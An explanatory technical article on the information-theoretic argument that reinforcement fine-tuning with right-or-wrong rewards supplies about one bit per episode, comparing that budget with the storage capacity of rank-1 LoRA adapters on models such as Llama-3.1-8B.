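# Bits per episode: how much information reinforcement fine-tuning receives and how small an adapter can hold it

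## What are reinforcement fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and bits of information?

Reinforcement fine-tuning improves a language model after its main training. The model generates answers to problems, a program scores them, and the scores determine small changes to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix how it responds. Some of the resulting gains need very few trainable numbers, or parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a model with 7.6 billion weights from 76% to 91% on a test of grade-school mathematics by training just 13 parameters. The researcher John Schulman had already argued in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, that reinforcement fine-tuning supplies only about one bit of information per scored answer, so a small number of parameters should be able to hold all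 of it.

### One step of reinforcement fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, four attempts at the same problem will usually produce four different answers.

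For a word problem whose answer is 42, the training program samples a group of four solutions, and a checking program compares each final answer with 42. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of rule, with a reward of 1 if the text contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The rule doesn't score the working, so a solution that reaches 42 through bad reasoning gets 1, and a careful solution with a mistake in the last line gets 0. An episode is one complete solution with its reward. A single score given at the end is called an outcome reward.

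Suppose that the first solution is right and the other three are wrong. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives the advantages: +0.75 for the right solution and −0.25 for each wrong one. The training program then moves the weights a small distance in the direction

g = ¼ × [0.75 ∇log π(o₁) − 0.25 ∇log π(o₂) − 0.25 ∇log π(o₃) − 0.25 ∇log π(o₄)]

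Here π(o) is the probability that the model assigns to the solution o, given the problem. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one entry per trainable weight that gives the direction in which log π(o) rises fastest. For a group of G answers with rewards R₁ to R_G, the general rule is

g = (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(oᵢ), where Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

This is a policy gradient, where "policy" means the model that is choosing. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so each token contributes its own term, and every term in an answer is multiplied by the same advantage. If the right solution is 800 tokens long, the update favours all 800, including a pointless detour as much as the step that solved the problem. Only repeated sampling can distinguish them. As Morris and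 colleagues note, features that go with reward accumulate over many samples and the rest cancel.

A toy model with a single trainable weight θ illustrates the size of the update. The weight sets the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) that the model multiplies instead of adding in this problem. Multiplying is correct, so p is also the pass rate, the probability that the model answers correctly. Suppose p starts at 25%. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.75 for the solution that multiplied and −p = −0.25 for each one that added. The update is therefore ¼ × (0.75 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.1875, and with a step size of 1 it raises the pass rate from 25% to 28.7%. A quarter of the update comes from the wrong answers, because making addition less likely makes multiplication more likely.

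Without the subtraction, the wrong answers would have contributed nothing to the update, because their reward is 0. Subtracting a baseline changes the noise in the update from one group to the next, but not the update's average direction, as Liu and colleagues show. The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so their gradients sum to 0, and the average of ∇log π over the model's own samples is also 0. Multiplying that average by a baseline leaves it at 0.

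The group mean includes the reward of the answer being compared with it, but this is harmless. Multiplying the advantage by G/(G−1) gives the answer's reward minus the mean reward of the other answers, which is a proper baseline. The factor is the same for every problem, so the step size can absorb it.

Many training programs also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. That is the form in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network to predict the reward and takes the prediction as its baseline; GRPO drops that network and takes the baseline from the group's own scores. For the four solutions above, the conventions give these multipliers:

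| | Reward | Minus group mean | Minus mean of the others | Group mean, then standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Each wrong solution | 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

Within a group, the columns agree in sign and proportion. The last column weights problems differently because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of sixteen with one right answer the standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.5 for an even split, so the division gives extra weight to problems that are very hard or very easy for the model. Liu and colleagues regard this as a bias and leave the division out. Thinking Machines Lab also describes subtracting the group mean without dividing, along with a correction for small differences between the probabilities that the sampling and training programs compute.

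Under any of these conventions, a group whose four answers are all wrong or all right produces no update, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. A model that never samples a correct solution to any of its training problems therefore cannot improve this way, however long it trains.

### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning begins with answers from elsewhere, which a person or another model has written. The training program raises the probability of each token in the example, given the problem and the tokens before it. In symbols, it minimises

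L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

where x is the problem and yₜ is the token at position t of the example answer. The gradient of this loss looks much like the policy gradient, since both add up ∇log π over tokens. They differ in where the text came from and in the multiplier. In supervised fine-tuning the text comes from outside and the multiplier is 1 for every token. In reinforcement fine-tuning the model generated the text itself, and the multiplier is the advantage.

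This greatly affects how much a model can learn from each piece of text. An example solution of 800 tokens contains 800 targets, each a single token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If the model gives "divide" a probability of 5% where the example has "divide", the training program can correct the model at that token. An episode of 800 tokens receives a single score, 0 or 1, for the whole text. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the information in a supervised example grows with the number of tokens, while the information in an episode stays roughly constant however long the answer is.

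Some of the extra targets may not be useful, because a written solution also contains its author's phrasing, layout and habits. The supervised loss gives a token of phrasing the same weight as a token of arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suspect that supervised training does worse with few trainable parameters because the model has to absorb many bits, only some of which are relevant to the task.

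### Low-rank adapters

Either method can train all of a model's weights, which is called full fine-tuning, or freeze them and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The usual adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Li, Zhang and Giannakis call it the standard approach for fine-tuning large models in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026).

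Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix W takes in a list of numbers x and puts out another list, Wx. LoRA replaces W with

W′ = W + γBA

W stays fixed, and training changes only the two thin matrices A and B. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The inner width r is the rank. The scale γ is a constant, usually written α/r.

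Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 entries of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 1, A is a single row of 4,096 numbers and B is a single column of 4,096, so the adapter has 8,192 trainable parameters, 2,048 times fewer. Each additional rank adds another 8,192. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the adapter for this matrix would have 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% of the full count.

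A rank-1 adapter can still change every entry of W, because multiplying a column by a row gives a full 4,096 × 4,096 grid, but it cannot change the entries independently. The change at row i and column j is the i-th number in B times the j-th number in A, times the scale. When the adapter runs, A reduces the input to one number that measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, and B adds a second pattern to the output in proportion to that number. A rank-8 adapter has eight such pairs of patterns, so its changes can be more varied, but rank does not limit how large the changes are.

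Hu and colleagues start B at zero and A at random values, so BA is zero and training begins from the original model. After training, the user can add γBA to W once, and the model then runs as fast as it did originally. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a rank-4 adapter on two of the matrices in each layer reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

They also reported that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3 on supervised tasks, even where the full rank was 12,288. Small adapters were already working before anyone counted the bits in a reward, so the bit-counting argument cannot be the only reason they work.

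### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Whether 8,192 parameters are few or many depends on how much they have to record. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, supplies the unit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, as with the toss of a fair coin. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the average information per toss is its entropy:

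H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In *Introduction to Information Theory and Data Science*, Rodrigues, Draper and colleagues explain the formula in terms of storage. A record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin takes 1,000 bits of memory, and no scheme can reliably use fewer. If the coin lands heads only 11% of the time, the record is mostly tails, so a good code can compress it. H(0.11) is about 0.5, so the compressed record needs about 500 bits, plus a small margin. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, so its tosses need no record.

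Entropy is the average information an outcome carries, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If a coin lands heads 11% of the time, a head carries log₂(1/0.11), or 3.2 bits, while a tail carries only 0.17 bits because it is less surprising. Tails are much more common, so the average is about half a bit.

A high entropy does not make a message informative about any particular thing. A page of random letters has plenty of entropy and no bearing on how a coin fell. For that one needs mutual information, the number of bits that observing one quantity reveals, on average, about another:

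I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The first term is the uncertainty about X beforehand, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result, but gets it wrong 11% of the time. Before the call, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards it is H(0.11), about 0.5 bits, so the call gave about half a bit of information about the coin. A friend who was always right would give the full bit, and one who called heads or tails at random would give no information.

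Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two quantities are independent, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. It is symmetric, so the call provides as much information about the coin as the coin does about the call. It also cannot exceed the entropy of either quantity. A call of "heads" or "tails" has at most one bit of entropy, so it can carry at most one bit of information about any subject, however complex.

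By the data processing inequality, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source. If the friend passes the call on to a second person, who mishears it 11% of the time, the second version is wrong in 19.6% of cases and carries only 0.29 bits about the coin. If the second person instead hears perfectly and writes ten pages about the call, those pages still contain no more than the original half bit about the coin. In symbols, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), with equality when the processing loses nothing relevant to X, as when someone translates the call into French. The "only through Y" condition is essential, because a writer who had also glimpsed the coin could put more information about it into the ten pages.

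In reinforcement fine-tuning, the weight update corresponds to those ten pages. It may consist of billions of numbers, but the training program computes it from the rewards and the text that the model generated. Given the weights at that moment, only the rewards depend on which answers the checking program accepts. Schulman derives the limit of about one bit per episode from this.

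## Why does one reward carry about one bit?

A checking program applies a fixed rule, the reward function R, to decide which answers earn a reward. The engineers know this rule, but the model's weights reflect only part of it at the start, and in reinforcement fine-tuning the rest can reach them only through the scores. To measure how much gets through, one can treat R as unknown and give each of many candidates a probability, just as one would for the two sides of a hidden coin. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats a learner's whole environment this way. The probabilities represent the designer's uncertainty about the environment, which may itself be perfectly regular.

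### The derivation

For one episode, Thinking Machines Lab writes the update as

G = S × Adv, with S = ∇log π(τ)

where τ is the text that the model generated and Adv is its advantage. (G now stands for the update, and K will stand for the number of answers in a group.) S has one entry for every trainable weight, while Adv is a single number. The history, h, consists of the current weights and everything that has happened in training so far. The aim is to limit I(G; R | h), the number of bits that the update reveals about the reward function to someone who already has the history.

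G is the product of S and Adv, so by the data processing inequality it cannot reveal more than the two of them do:

I(G; R | h) ≤ I(S, Adv; R | h)

The chain rule for mutual information splits the right-hand side into what S reveals and what Adv adds to it:

I(S, Adv; R | h) = I(S; R | h) + I(Adv; R | S, h)

The term I(S; R | h) is 0. The sampling program draws the text from the model's probabilities using random numbers, and it never consults the answer key. With the weights fixed, the model would write the same texts with the same probabilities if the key had 36 where it now has 42. The text therefore reveals nothing new about R, and neither does S, which the training program computes from the text and the weights. That leaves

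I(G; R | h) ≤ I(Adv; R | S, h) ≤ H(Adv | S, h) ≤ H(Adv | h) ≤ log₂ B

Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so it is at most H(Adv | S, h). Removing S from the condition cannot lower the entropy, so H(Adv | S, h) is at most H(Adv | h). A quantity with B possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ B bits. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the baseline is fixed in advance, B is 2 and the limit is one bit. This limit does not depend on the number of weights in the model.

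The condition "given the history" matters because the text comes to reflect R as training goes on. If the checking program has rewarded multiplication, the model multiplies more often, and someone who read only its later answers could guess what earns a reward. But that information arrived with the earlier rewards, so it should not be counted again.

The condition also assumes an observer who can work out everything the weights imply. In practice, people sample from a model to learn what it tends to answer, and a hundred samples that mostly end in 42 are a useful hint that 42 is right. In information theory, that hint counts as already present in the weights. Lu and colleagues recount that Shannon's approach was to establish what is possible first and study how much computation it takes later.

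Subtracting the group's mean reward as a baseline slightly complicates the count. In a group of four answers, each answer's advantage can take seven values from −0.75 to +0.75, and at a pass rate of 50% its entropy is 2.7 bits. The excess over one bit comes from the other three rewards, which are included in the mean. But all four advantages are computed from the same four right-or-wrong rewards, so the group still supplies at most four bits. Counting rewards instead of advantages avoids counting the same information more than once.

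### What the bits identify, and how they add up

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the bits identify which of a set of possible reward functions applies. Suppose a problem has eight equally likely answer keys. Identifying the right one takes three bits, so a learner with right-or-wrong rewards needs at least three episodes to be sure of it, even if every reward carries a full bit. The learner doesn't need to distinguish between reward functions that make the same behaviour best, as two of them may. For that reason Thinking Machines Lab also describes the bits as identifying a class of optimal policies.

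The chain rule extends the limit to many episodes. Write rₙ for the reward in episode n, τₙ for its text and hₙ for the history up to its end. Then

I(R; h_N | h₀) = Σ I(R; rₙ | τₙ, hₙ₋₁) ≤ Σ H(rₙ | hₙ₋₁) ≤ N

for N episodes with right-or-wrong rewards. The training program computes the final weights from the history, so they too contain at most N new bits about R. Whatever the pretrained model already contained about the task is in h₀ and doesn't count towards the total. A reward that the history makes predictable adds nothing. If the model submits exactly the same answer to the same problem twice, for example, the second reward is a foregone conclusion.

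The reasoning comes from optimisation research that predates language-model fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab credits a 2009 conference paper by Maxim Raginsky and Alexander Rakhlin. In their setting, an algorithm looks for the lowest point of an unknown bowl-shaped function. It chooses a point, queries an oracle for the function's height and slope there, and uses the result to choose the next point. The fuller version of the paper, *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming* (Raginsky and Rakhlin, 2010), proves that the algorithm must accumulate enough information about the function before it can find the lowest point, which sets a minimum number of queries.

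Their simplest example is the function ½(x − θ)², where θ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. If the oracle's replies are exact, one query is enough, because the algorithm can solve for θ from the slope, x − θ. If the replies contain random noise with variance σ², the number of queries needed grows in proportion to σ²/ε, where ε is the permitted error. An exact real number can carry unlimited information in one reply, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit on average.

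More information about the reward function does not always mean better performance. In *Evolution of Information in Interactive Decision Making*, Gu et al. (2025) studied multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. They found that the learner with the highest probability of success is not necessarily the one with the most mutual information. The bound also counts every bit equally, even though a learner might use one bit to determine which of two methods works on a thousand problems and another to settle only a detail of one answer.

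### How the pass rate changes the count

One bit is the maximum for a right-or-wrong reward, and a reward carries that much only if success and failure are equally likely. At any other pass rate p, the limit is the entropy H(p):

| Pass rate | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure | Average bits per episode | Episodes needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
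| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.01 | 88 |

If p is the pass rate, a success carries log₂(1/p) bits and a failure carries log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits. At a pass rate of 0.1, the average is 0.1 × 3.3 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits.

The machine-learning researcher Rishabh Agarwal raised this difference between outcomes in a Twitter debate about the Thinking Machines Lab article, arguing that a reward confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than one confirming a one-in-ten solution. The first reward does carry more information, about 20 bits compared with 3.3. But the model fails about a million times for each one-in-a-million success, and each failure provides almost no information, so the average is only about 0.00002 bits per episode. The one-bit limit applies to this average, so an occasional success can carry 20 bits without violating it.

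Whether the rarer success also changes the weights more depends on the training rule. If the baseline equals the pass rate, the advantage of a success is 0.9 for the one-in-ten solution and almost exactly 1 for the one-in-a-million solution. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, would turn these advantages into 3 and 1,000 in a sufficiently large group. Neither rule scales the update by the number of bits.

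The table is symmetrical, so a pass rate of 0.9 gives 0.47 bits, the same as 0.1. As a model masters a problem, success becomes more predictable and each further reward carries less information. Raginsky and Rakhlin found a similar "law of diminishing returns" for a wide class of optimisation methods, where the signal weakens relative to the noise as the algorithm approaches the optimum. Their theorem is about bowl-shaped functions, so it doesn't cover language models, but the fall in H(p) as p approaches 1 is enough to produce the same pattern here.

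The average pass rate over many problems doesn't determine how much information each reward carries. Suppose a model scores 50% on a training set because it always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Anyone who knows the pass rate for each problem can predict every reward, so the rewards carry no information. If the model instead solves half of the problems 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, each reward carries up to 0.47 bits. Each reward can carry a full bit only if the pass rate is 50% on every problem.

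Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model that never succeeds learns nothing, because the entropy of the advantage is then 0. A very low pass rate often has the same effect. In one experiment, the lab sampled 32 answers to each problem. At a pass rate of 0.001, all 32 would be wrong 97% of the time, making every advantage 0. The 32 failures contain about 0.05 bits of information in total, but subtracting the group mean discards it, so the update can carry less information than the rewards.

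### Several answers to one problem

A group of answers to one problem can supply far less than one bit per answer, even when the pass rate is moderate. Morris and colleagues calculate the relevant information in k answers to a problem as k times the entropy of the reward, which is at most k bits. This is exact only if the rewards are independent. But answers to the same problem share an answer key, so two answers that both end in 42 must receive the same reward.

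A toy task shows how much the information in different rewards can overlap. The problem has one correct final symbol, C, which is equally likely to be any of V symbols. The model writes K answers, and the checking program gives 1 to each answer that ends in C and 0 to the rest. Suppose four answers end in 42, 42, 36 and 48. If C is 42, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If C is 36, they are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and if it is 48, they are 0, 0, 0 and 1. If C is anything else, all four rewards are 0. Only four patterns are possible instead of sixteen, so the rewards carry at most two bits.

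If the K answers contain M different final symbols, the rewards can form M + 1 patterns: one for each symbol that might be right, and one in which every answer is wrong. The rewards therefore carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits, and since M is at most K, this cannot exceed log₂(K + 1). Four answers can supply at most 2.3 bits, and 32 answers at most 5.0.

The toy task also has an exact value. Each of the M symbols is correct with probability 1/V, and every answer is wrong with probability (V − M)/V. The entropy of the reward pattern is therefore

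I = log₂ V − ((V − M)/V) × log₂(V − M)

When three answers end in different symbols and there are four candidates, the four reward patterns are equally likely and the rewards carry the full two bits. With 100 candidates, all three answers are wrong 97% of the time, and the rewards carry only 0.24 bits.

A reward can carry far less than one bit when the model has to find a single correct answer. Identifying C among 1,024 candidates takes ten bits, so a person who could ask any yes-or-no question would find it in ten questions by halving the candidates each time. The model can only propose one candidate per attempt, so each reward carries about 0.011 bits at first, and a search that never repeats a candidate takes about 512 attempts on average.

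The limit of log₂(K + 1) bits holds only if the problem has exactly one right final symbol and the reward depends only on that symbol. It fails for many programming tasks. If the model writes four different programs and the checking program runs tests on each, any combination of the four programs might pass. All sixteen reward patterns are then possible, so the limit returns to four bits. The log₂(K + 1) limit also requires the model to write its answers without help from the answer key, since otherwise the text itself could reveal C.

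Other simplifications matter less. The limit holds even when the candidates aren't equally likely, although the exact formula assumes they are. Random errors by the checking program would create more patterns without adding information about C, because a corrupted reward can reveal no more than a correct one. For ordinary mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, one bit per sampled answer is therefore usually an overestimate.

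### What a correct example is worth

Suppose that a teacher who knows the reward function supplies a correct answer. In another toy task there are N possible answers, a fraction α of them are correct, and any answer is equally likely to be among the correct ones. The teacher picks one of the correct answers at random. For someone who doesn't know the reward function, the teacher's choice could be any of N answers, so its entropy is log₂ N. For someone who does know it, only αN answers are possible and the entropy is log₂(αN). The difference is the information that the example carries about the reward function:

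log₂ N − log₂(αN) = log₂(1/α)

An example provides about 10 bits if one answer in a thousand is correct, and about 20 bits if one in a million is.

Ahmad Beirami, another participant in the Twitter debate, used this quantity to criticise Thinking Machines Lab's contrast with supervised fine-tuning, where the bits grow with the number of tokens. Beirami argued that the comparison should be between a constant and log(1/α), in which the length of the answer doesn't appear.

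The two comparisons differ because Thinking Machines Lab counts all the information in an example's text, including its phrasing and layout, while Beirami counts only what the example reveals about which answers are correct. Memorising an 800-token solution might take hundreds of bits, of which perhaps ten concern correctness. The two counts would agree only if exactly one text were correct. *LoRA Without Regret* acknowledges that perfect memorisation takes more capacity than learning that generalises. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts that each sampled answer provides about one bit, but argues that all of this bit is relevant to the task, unlike most of the bits in ordinary text.

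A correct example carries more information than a reward because the teacher has already done the search. If the lab has to find the example by sampling from the model, it needs about 1,000 attempts at a pass rate of 0.001. The rewards for those attempts supply at most 1,000 × 0.0114 = 11.4 bits, about ten from the success and the rest from the failures. Supervised fine-tuning on the successful answers provides no more information about correctness per sampled answer than the rewards did.

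### Richer rewards

Susan Zhang objected that the one-bit limit comes from giving each episode a single right-or-wrong score, and that rewards for intermediate steps or individual tokens could supply much more information. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that the limit isn't fundamental to reinforcement learning.

Consider a task in which the model must produce a secret string of ten symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The checking program could report on the model's attempt in three ways:

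| Feedback on the attempt | Possible reports | Average information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole string is right | 2 | 0.011 bits |
| How many symbols are right | 11 | 2.7 bits |
| Whether each symbol is right | 1,024 | 10 bits |

If each symbol gets its own reward, one attempt reveals the entire string, because the learner can keep the symbols that were right and flip the others. In general, T right-or-wrong token rewards can carry up to T bits, but they carry less if some are predictable from the others.

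The number of correct symbols is a graded reward that can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The average is lower because scores near five are much more common than scores near zero or ten. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) does the same calculation for tasks without a checkable answer. A score from 1 to 10 can carry at most 3.3 bits, and a score in the 16-bit number format bf16 can carry at most 16. The limit for written feedback is much higher, at about 17,600 bits for a comment of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000.

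These figures are based on how many different messages the feedback could contain, so they overstate what it would reveal about an answer's quality. Much of a written comment is grammar and phrasing, and a judge who gives the same answer a 6 one day and an 8 the next supplies less than 3.3 bits. Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. *LLM-as-a-Coach* points out that scores no longer distinguish between answers once every answer receives the highest score.

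Yingru Li made a similar argument about finer-grained feedback in the essay *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning*. According to Qi Lu's summary in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (2025), a single advantage for the whole episode limits the information to log₂ B bits, while a separate advantage at each step raises the limit to H(r), the entropy of the rewards. The summary describes B as the batch size, the number of episodes in an update. In the Thinking Machines Lab derivation, B is the number of values the advantage can take, and a larger batch wouldn't raise the limit for each episode.

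Giving each token its own advantage adds information only if there are also more rewards. PPO can calculate a different advantage for every token because its second network predicts the final reward from each position in the text. But training fits that network to earlier rewards, which are already part of the history. If the only new observation is one right-or-wrong score, all the token advantages together can provide at most one more bit of information about the reward function.

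### When the text reveals the environment

The derivation assumes that the text reveals nothing new about R. That is true when a model solves a mathematics problem without outside help, but it can be false when the model uses tools. Suppose the model runs a program and receives the error message "expected 42, got 36". What the model writes next depends on that message, so S can carry information about the answer key. The term I(S; R | h) is then no longer 0, and the one-bit limit no longer follows.

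A policy gradient uses this extra information only indirectly. It makes the model's own words more or less likely according to the advantage, but doesn't train the model to predict the error message. If the advantage is 0, the message has no effect on the weights, however informative it is.

Model-based reinforcement learning, in contrast, trains the learner to predict what the environment will do next. It can then learn from every observation, even in an episode that fails. A robot that drops a cup gets a reward of 0, but it can still learn from how the cup slipped, how fast it fell and where it landed. Thinking Machines Lab cites model-based methods as a reason the claim of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients.

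More information isn't always useful, or even possible to keep. Lu and colleagues measure what a learner could know about its environment by the mutual information between the environment and the whole history of actions and observations. For a program that plays arcade games from the screen, this quantity can be enormous, because the images reveal a great deal about how each game works. A program with limited memory must discard most of it. One common design focuses on estimating how much reward each joystick action will lead to. Lu and colleagues argue that bits are only a means to reward, so a designer has to weigh the resources that particular bits require against how much they contribute.

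### One score and billions of coordinates

Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora discussed a different puzzle in the Twitter debate. The reward is a single number, but the gradient is a very long list of numbers and seems able to carry much more than one bit.

An update can carry more than one bit, but the additional bits are not about the reward function. Suppose the baseline is 0.25. Once the model has written its answer, an engineer can calculate S and both possible updates, 0.75 × S and −0.25 × S, before the checking program runs. Each update may contain billions of numbers, but the reward only selects one of the two, which conveys at most one bit.

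The rest of the information in the update is about which text the sampling program randomly drew. A different draw would have given a different S, and so a different change to the weights. The bound therefore doesn't limit how far the weights move, or how many bits it would take to fully describe their new values.

An engineer who kept the starting weights, the problems, the training program and its random numbers could still recreate the final weights exactly from the list of rewards, by repeating every update. With right-or-wrong rewards, that list takes at most one bit per episode. But this method requires running the training again. An adapter has to produce the new behaviour directly, so a short list of rewards does not guarantee that a small adapter will be enough.

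## How do the bits in a training run compare with what an adapter can store?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a small adapter is enough by comparing the bits that the rewards in a training run can supply with the bits that the adapter can hold. In its main example, the lab trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on about 10,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and sampled 32 answers to each. That makes about 320,000 episodes and, at one bit each, at most about 320,000 bits.

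### What the rewards can supply

The lab does the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model that DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement fine-tuning alone. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report that the run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem. That makes 5,324,800 episodes, or about 5.3 million bits.

Both totals are upper limits. Pass rates away from 50% and the overlap between answers to the same problem each lower the count:

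| Assumption | MATH run | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per answer | 320,000 bits | 5.3 million bits |
| A pass rate of 10% on every problem | 150,000 bits | 2.5 million bits |
| One correct final answer per problem | 50,000 bits | 1.4 million bits |

The second row uses 0.47 bits per reward. The last row uses the limit of log₂(K + 1) bits for K answers to one problem, which is 5.0 bits for 32 answers and 4.1 bits for 16. That limit suits the MATH run better than the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, which also included programming problems.

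DeepSeek's reward also covered format, adding a score for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags to the score for accuracy. If each score is 0 or 1, the sum has three possible values and can carry up to 1.58 bits, which would raise the upper limit to 8.4 million bits. However, the format score would add very little information once the model used the tags nearly every time.

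In real runs, many rewards never affect the weights. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports training three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics problems. The share of answer groups that contained both right and wrong answers was only 34% for the model with 0.6 billion weights and 49% for the model with 4 billion. In every other group, all the advantages were zero. At those rates, between 110,000 and 160,000 of the 320,000 rewards in the MATH run would have contributed to an update.

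### Counting the parameters of a rank-1 adapter

A rank-1 adapter adds one parameter for each input and each output of a weight matrix. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions needed to count these parameters. The 8-billion-weight model has 32 layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part uses four matrices to move information between positions in the text. The MLP then processes each position separately, using three larger matrices.

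| Matrix in each layer | Inputs | Outputs | Rank-1 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Attention: key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention: value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention: output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| MLP: gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| MLP: up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| MLP: down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| Whole layer | | | 81,920 |

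Over 32 layers this comes to 2,621,440 adapter parameters, about one for every 2,700 weights in the matrices they adapt. Two thirds of the adapter parameters are for the MLP matrices.

Thinking Machines Lab gives the figure as 3 million. The difference probably comes from rounding and one extra matrix, which turns the last layer's 4,096 outputs into a score for each of 128,000 tokens. A rank-1 adapter for that matrix has 132,096 parameters, which brings the total to 2.75 million. That agrees with the lab's figure of 0.70 billion parameters at rank 256, or about 2.7 million per rank.

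### How many bits a parameter can store

The adapter's 2.6 million parameters take up 42 million bits if each is stored as a 16-bit number. Training cannot put useful information into all of those bits, because many nearby values of a parameter produce almost the same behaviour. Researchers therefore measure capacity by training a model on data whose information content is known and checking how much of the data the model can reproduce.

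Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries log₂ 67,200, or 16 bits, and a city chosen from 200 carries 7.6. The five attributes together carry about 47 bits per person. A sixth attribute, the city where the person worked, added no bits because the employer determined it.

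The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 presentations. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each didn't reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines Lab takes its figure of 2 bits per parameter from this work.

A later experiment, reported in *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), replaced the biographies with random strings, which contain no grammar or other pattern to learn. Each string has 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and the whole string carries 704. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, a compression program that uses the model's predictions needs only 64 bits to encode the string, so the weights must hold the other 640.

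As the researchers trained on more strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, since a better training method might have stored more. The number also depends on the model and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers (the usual type of language model) trained to memorise random labels.

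All of these experiments trained whole models from random starting weights. An adapter instead modifies the output of a frozen network that already makes predictions, and those predictions can make new data harder to store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-string test with adapters. Before adapter training, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, needed 1,068 bits to encode a 704-bit string because it had been trained to predict ordinary text. The adapter had to eliminate the extra 364 bits before the test counted anything as stored.

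| What the researchers trained | Parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of a small model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on the same model | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-1 adapter on the same model | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 550,000 | 2.53 |
| Rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.15 million | 2.00 |
| Rank-1 adapter on Pythia-70M | 49,000 | 0.73 |

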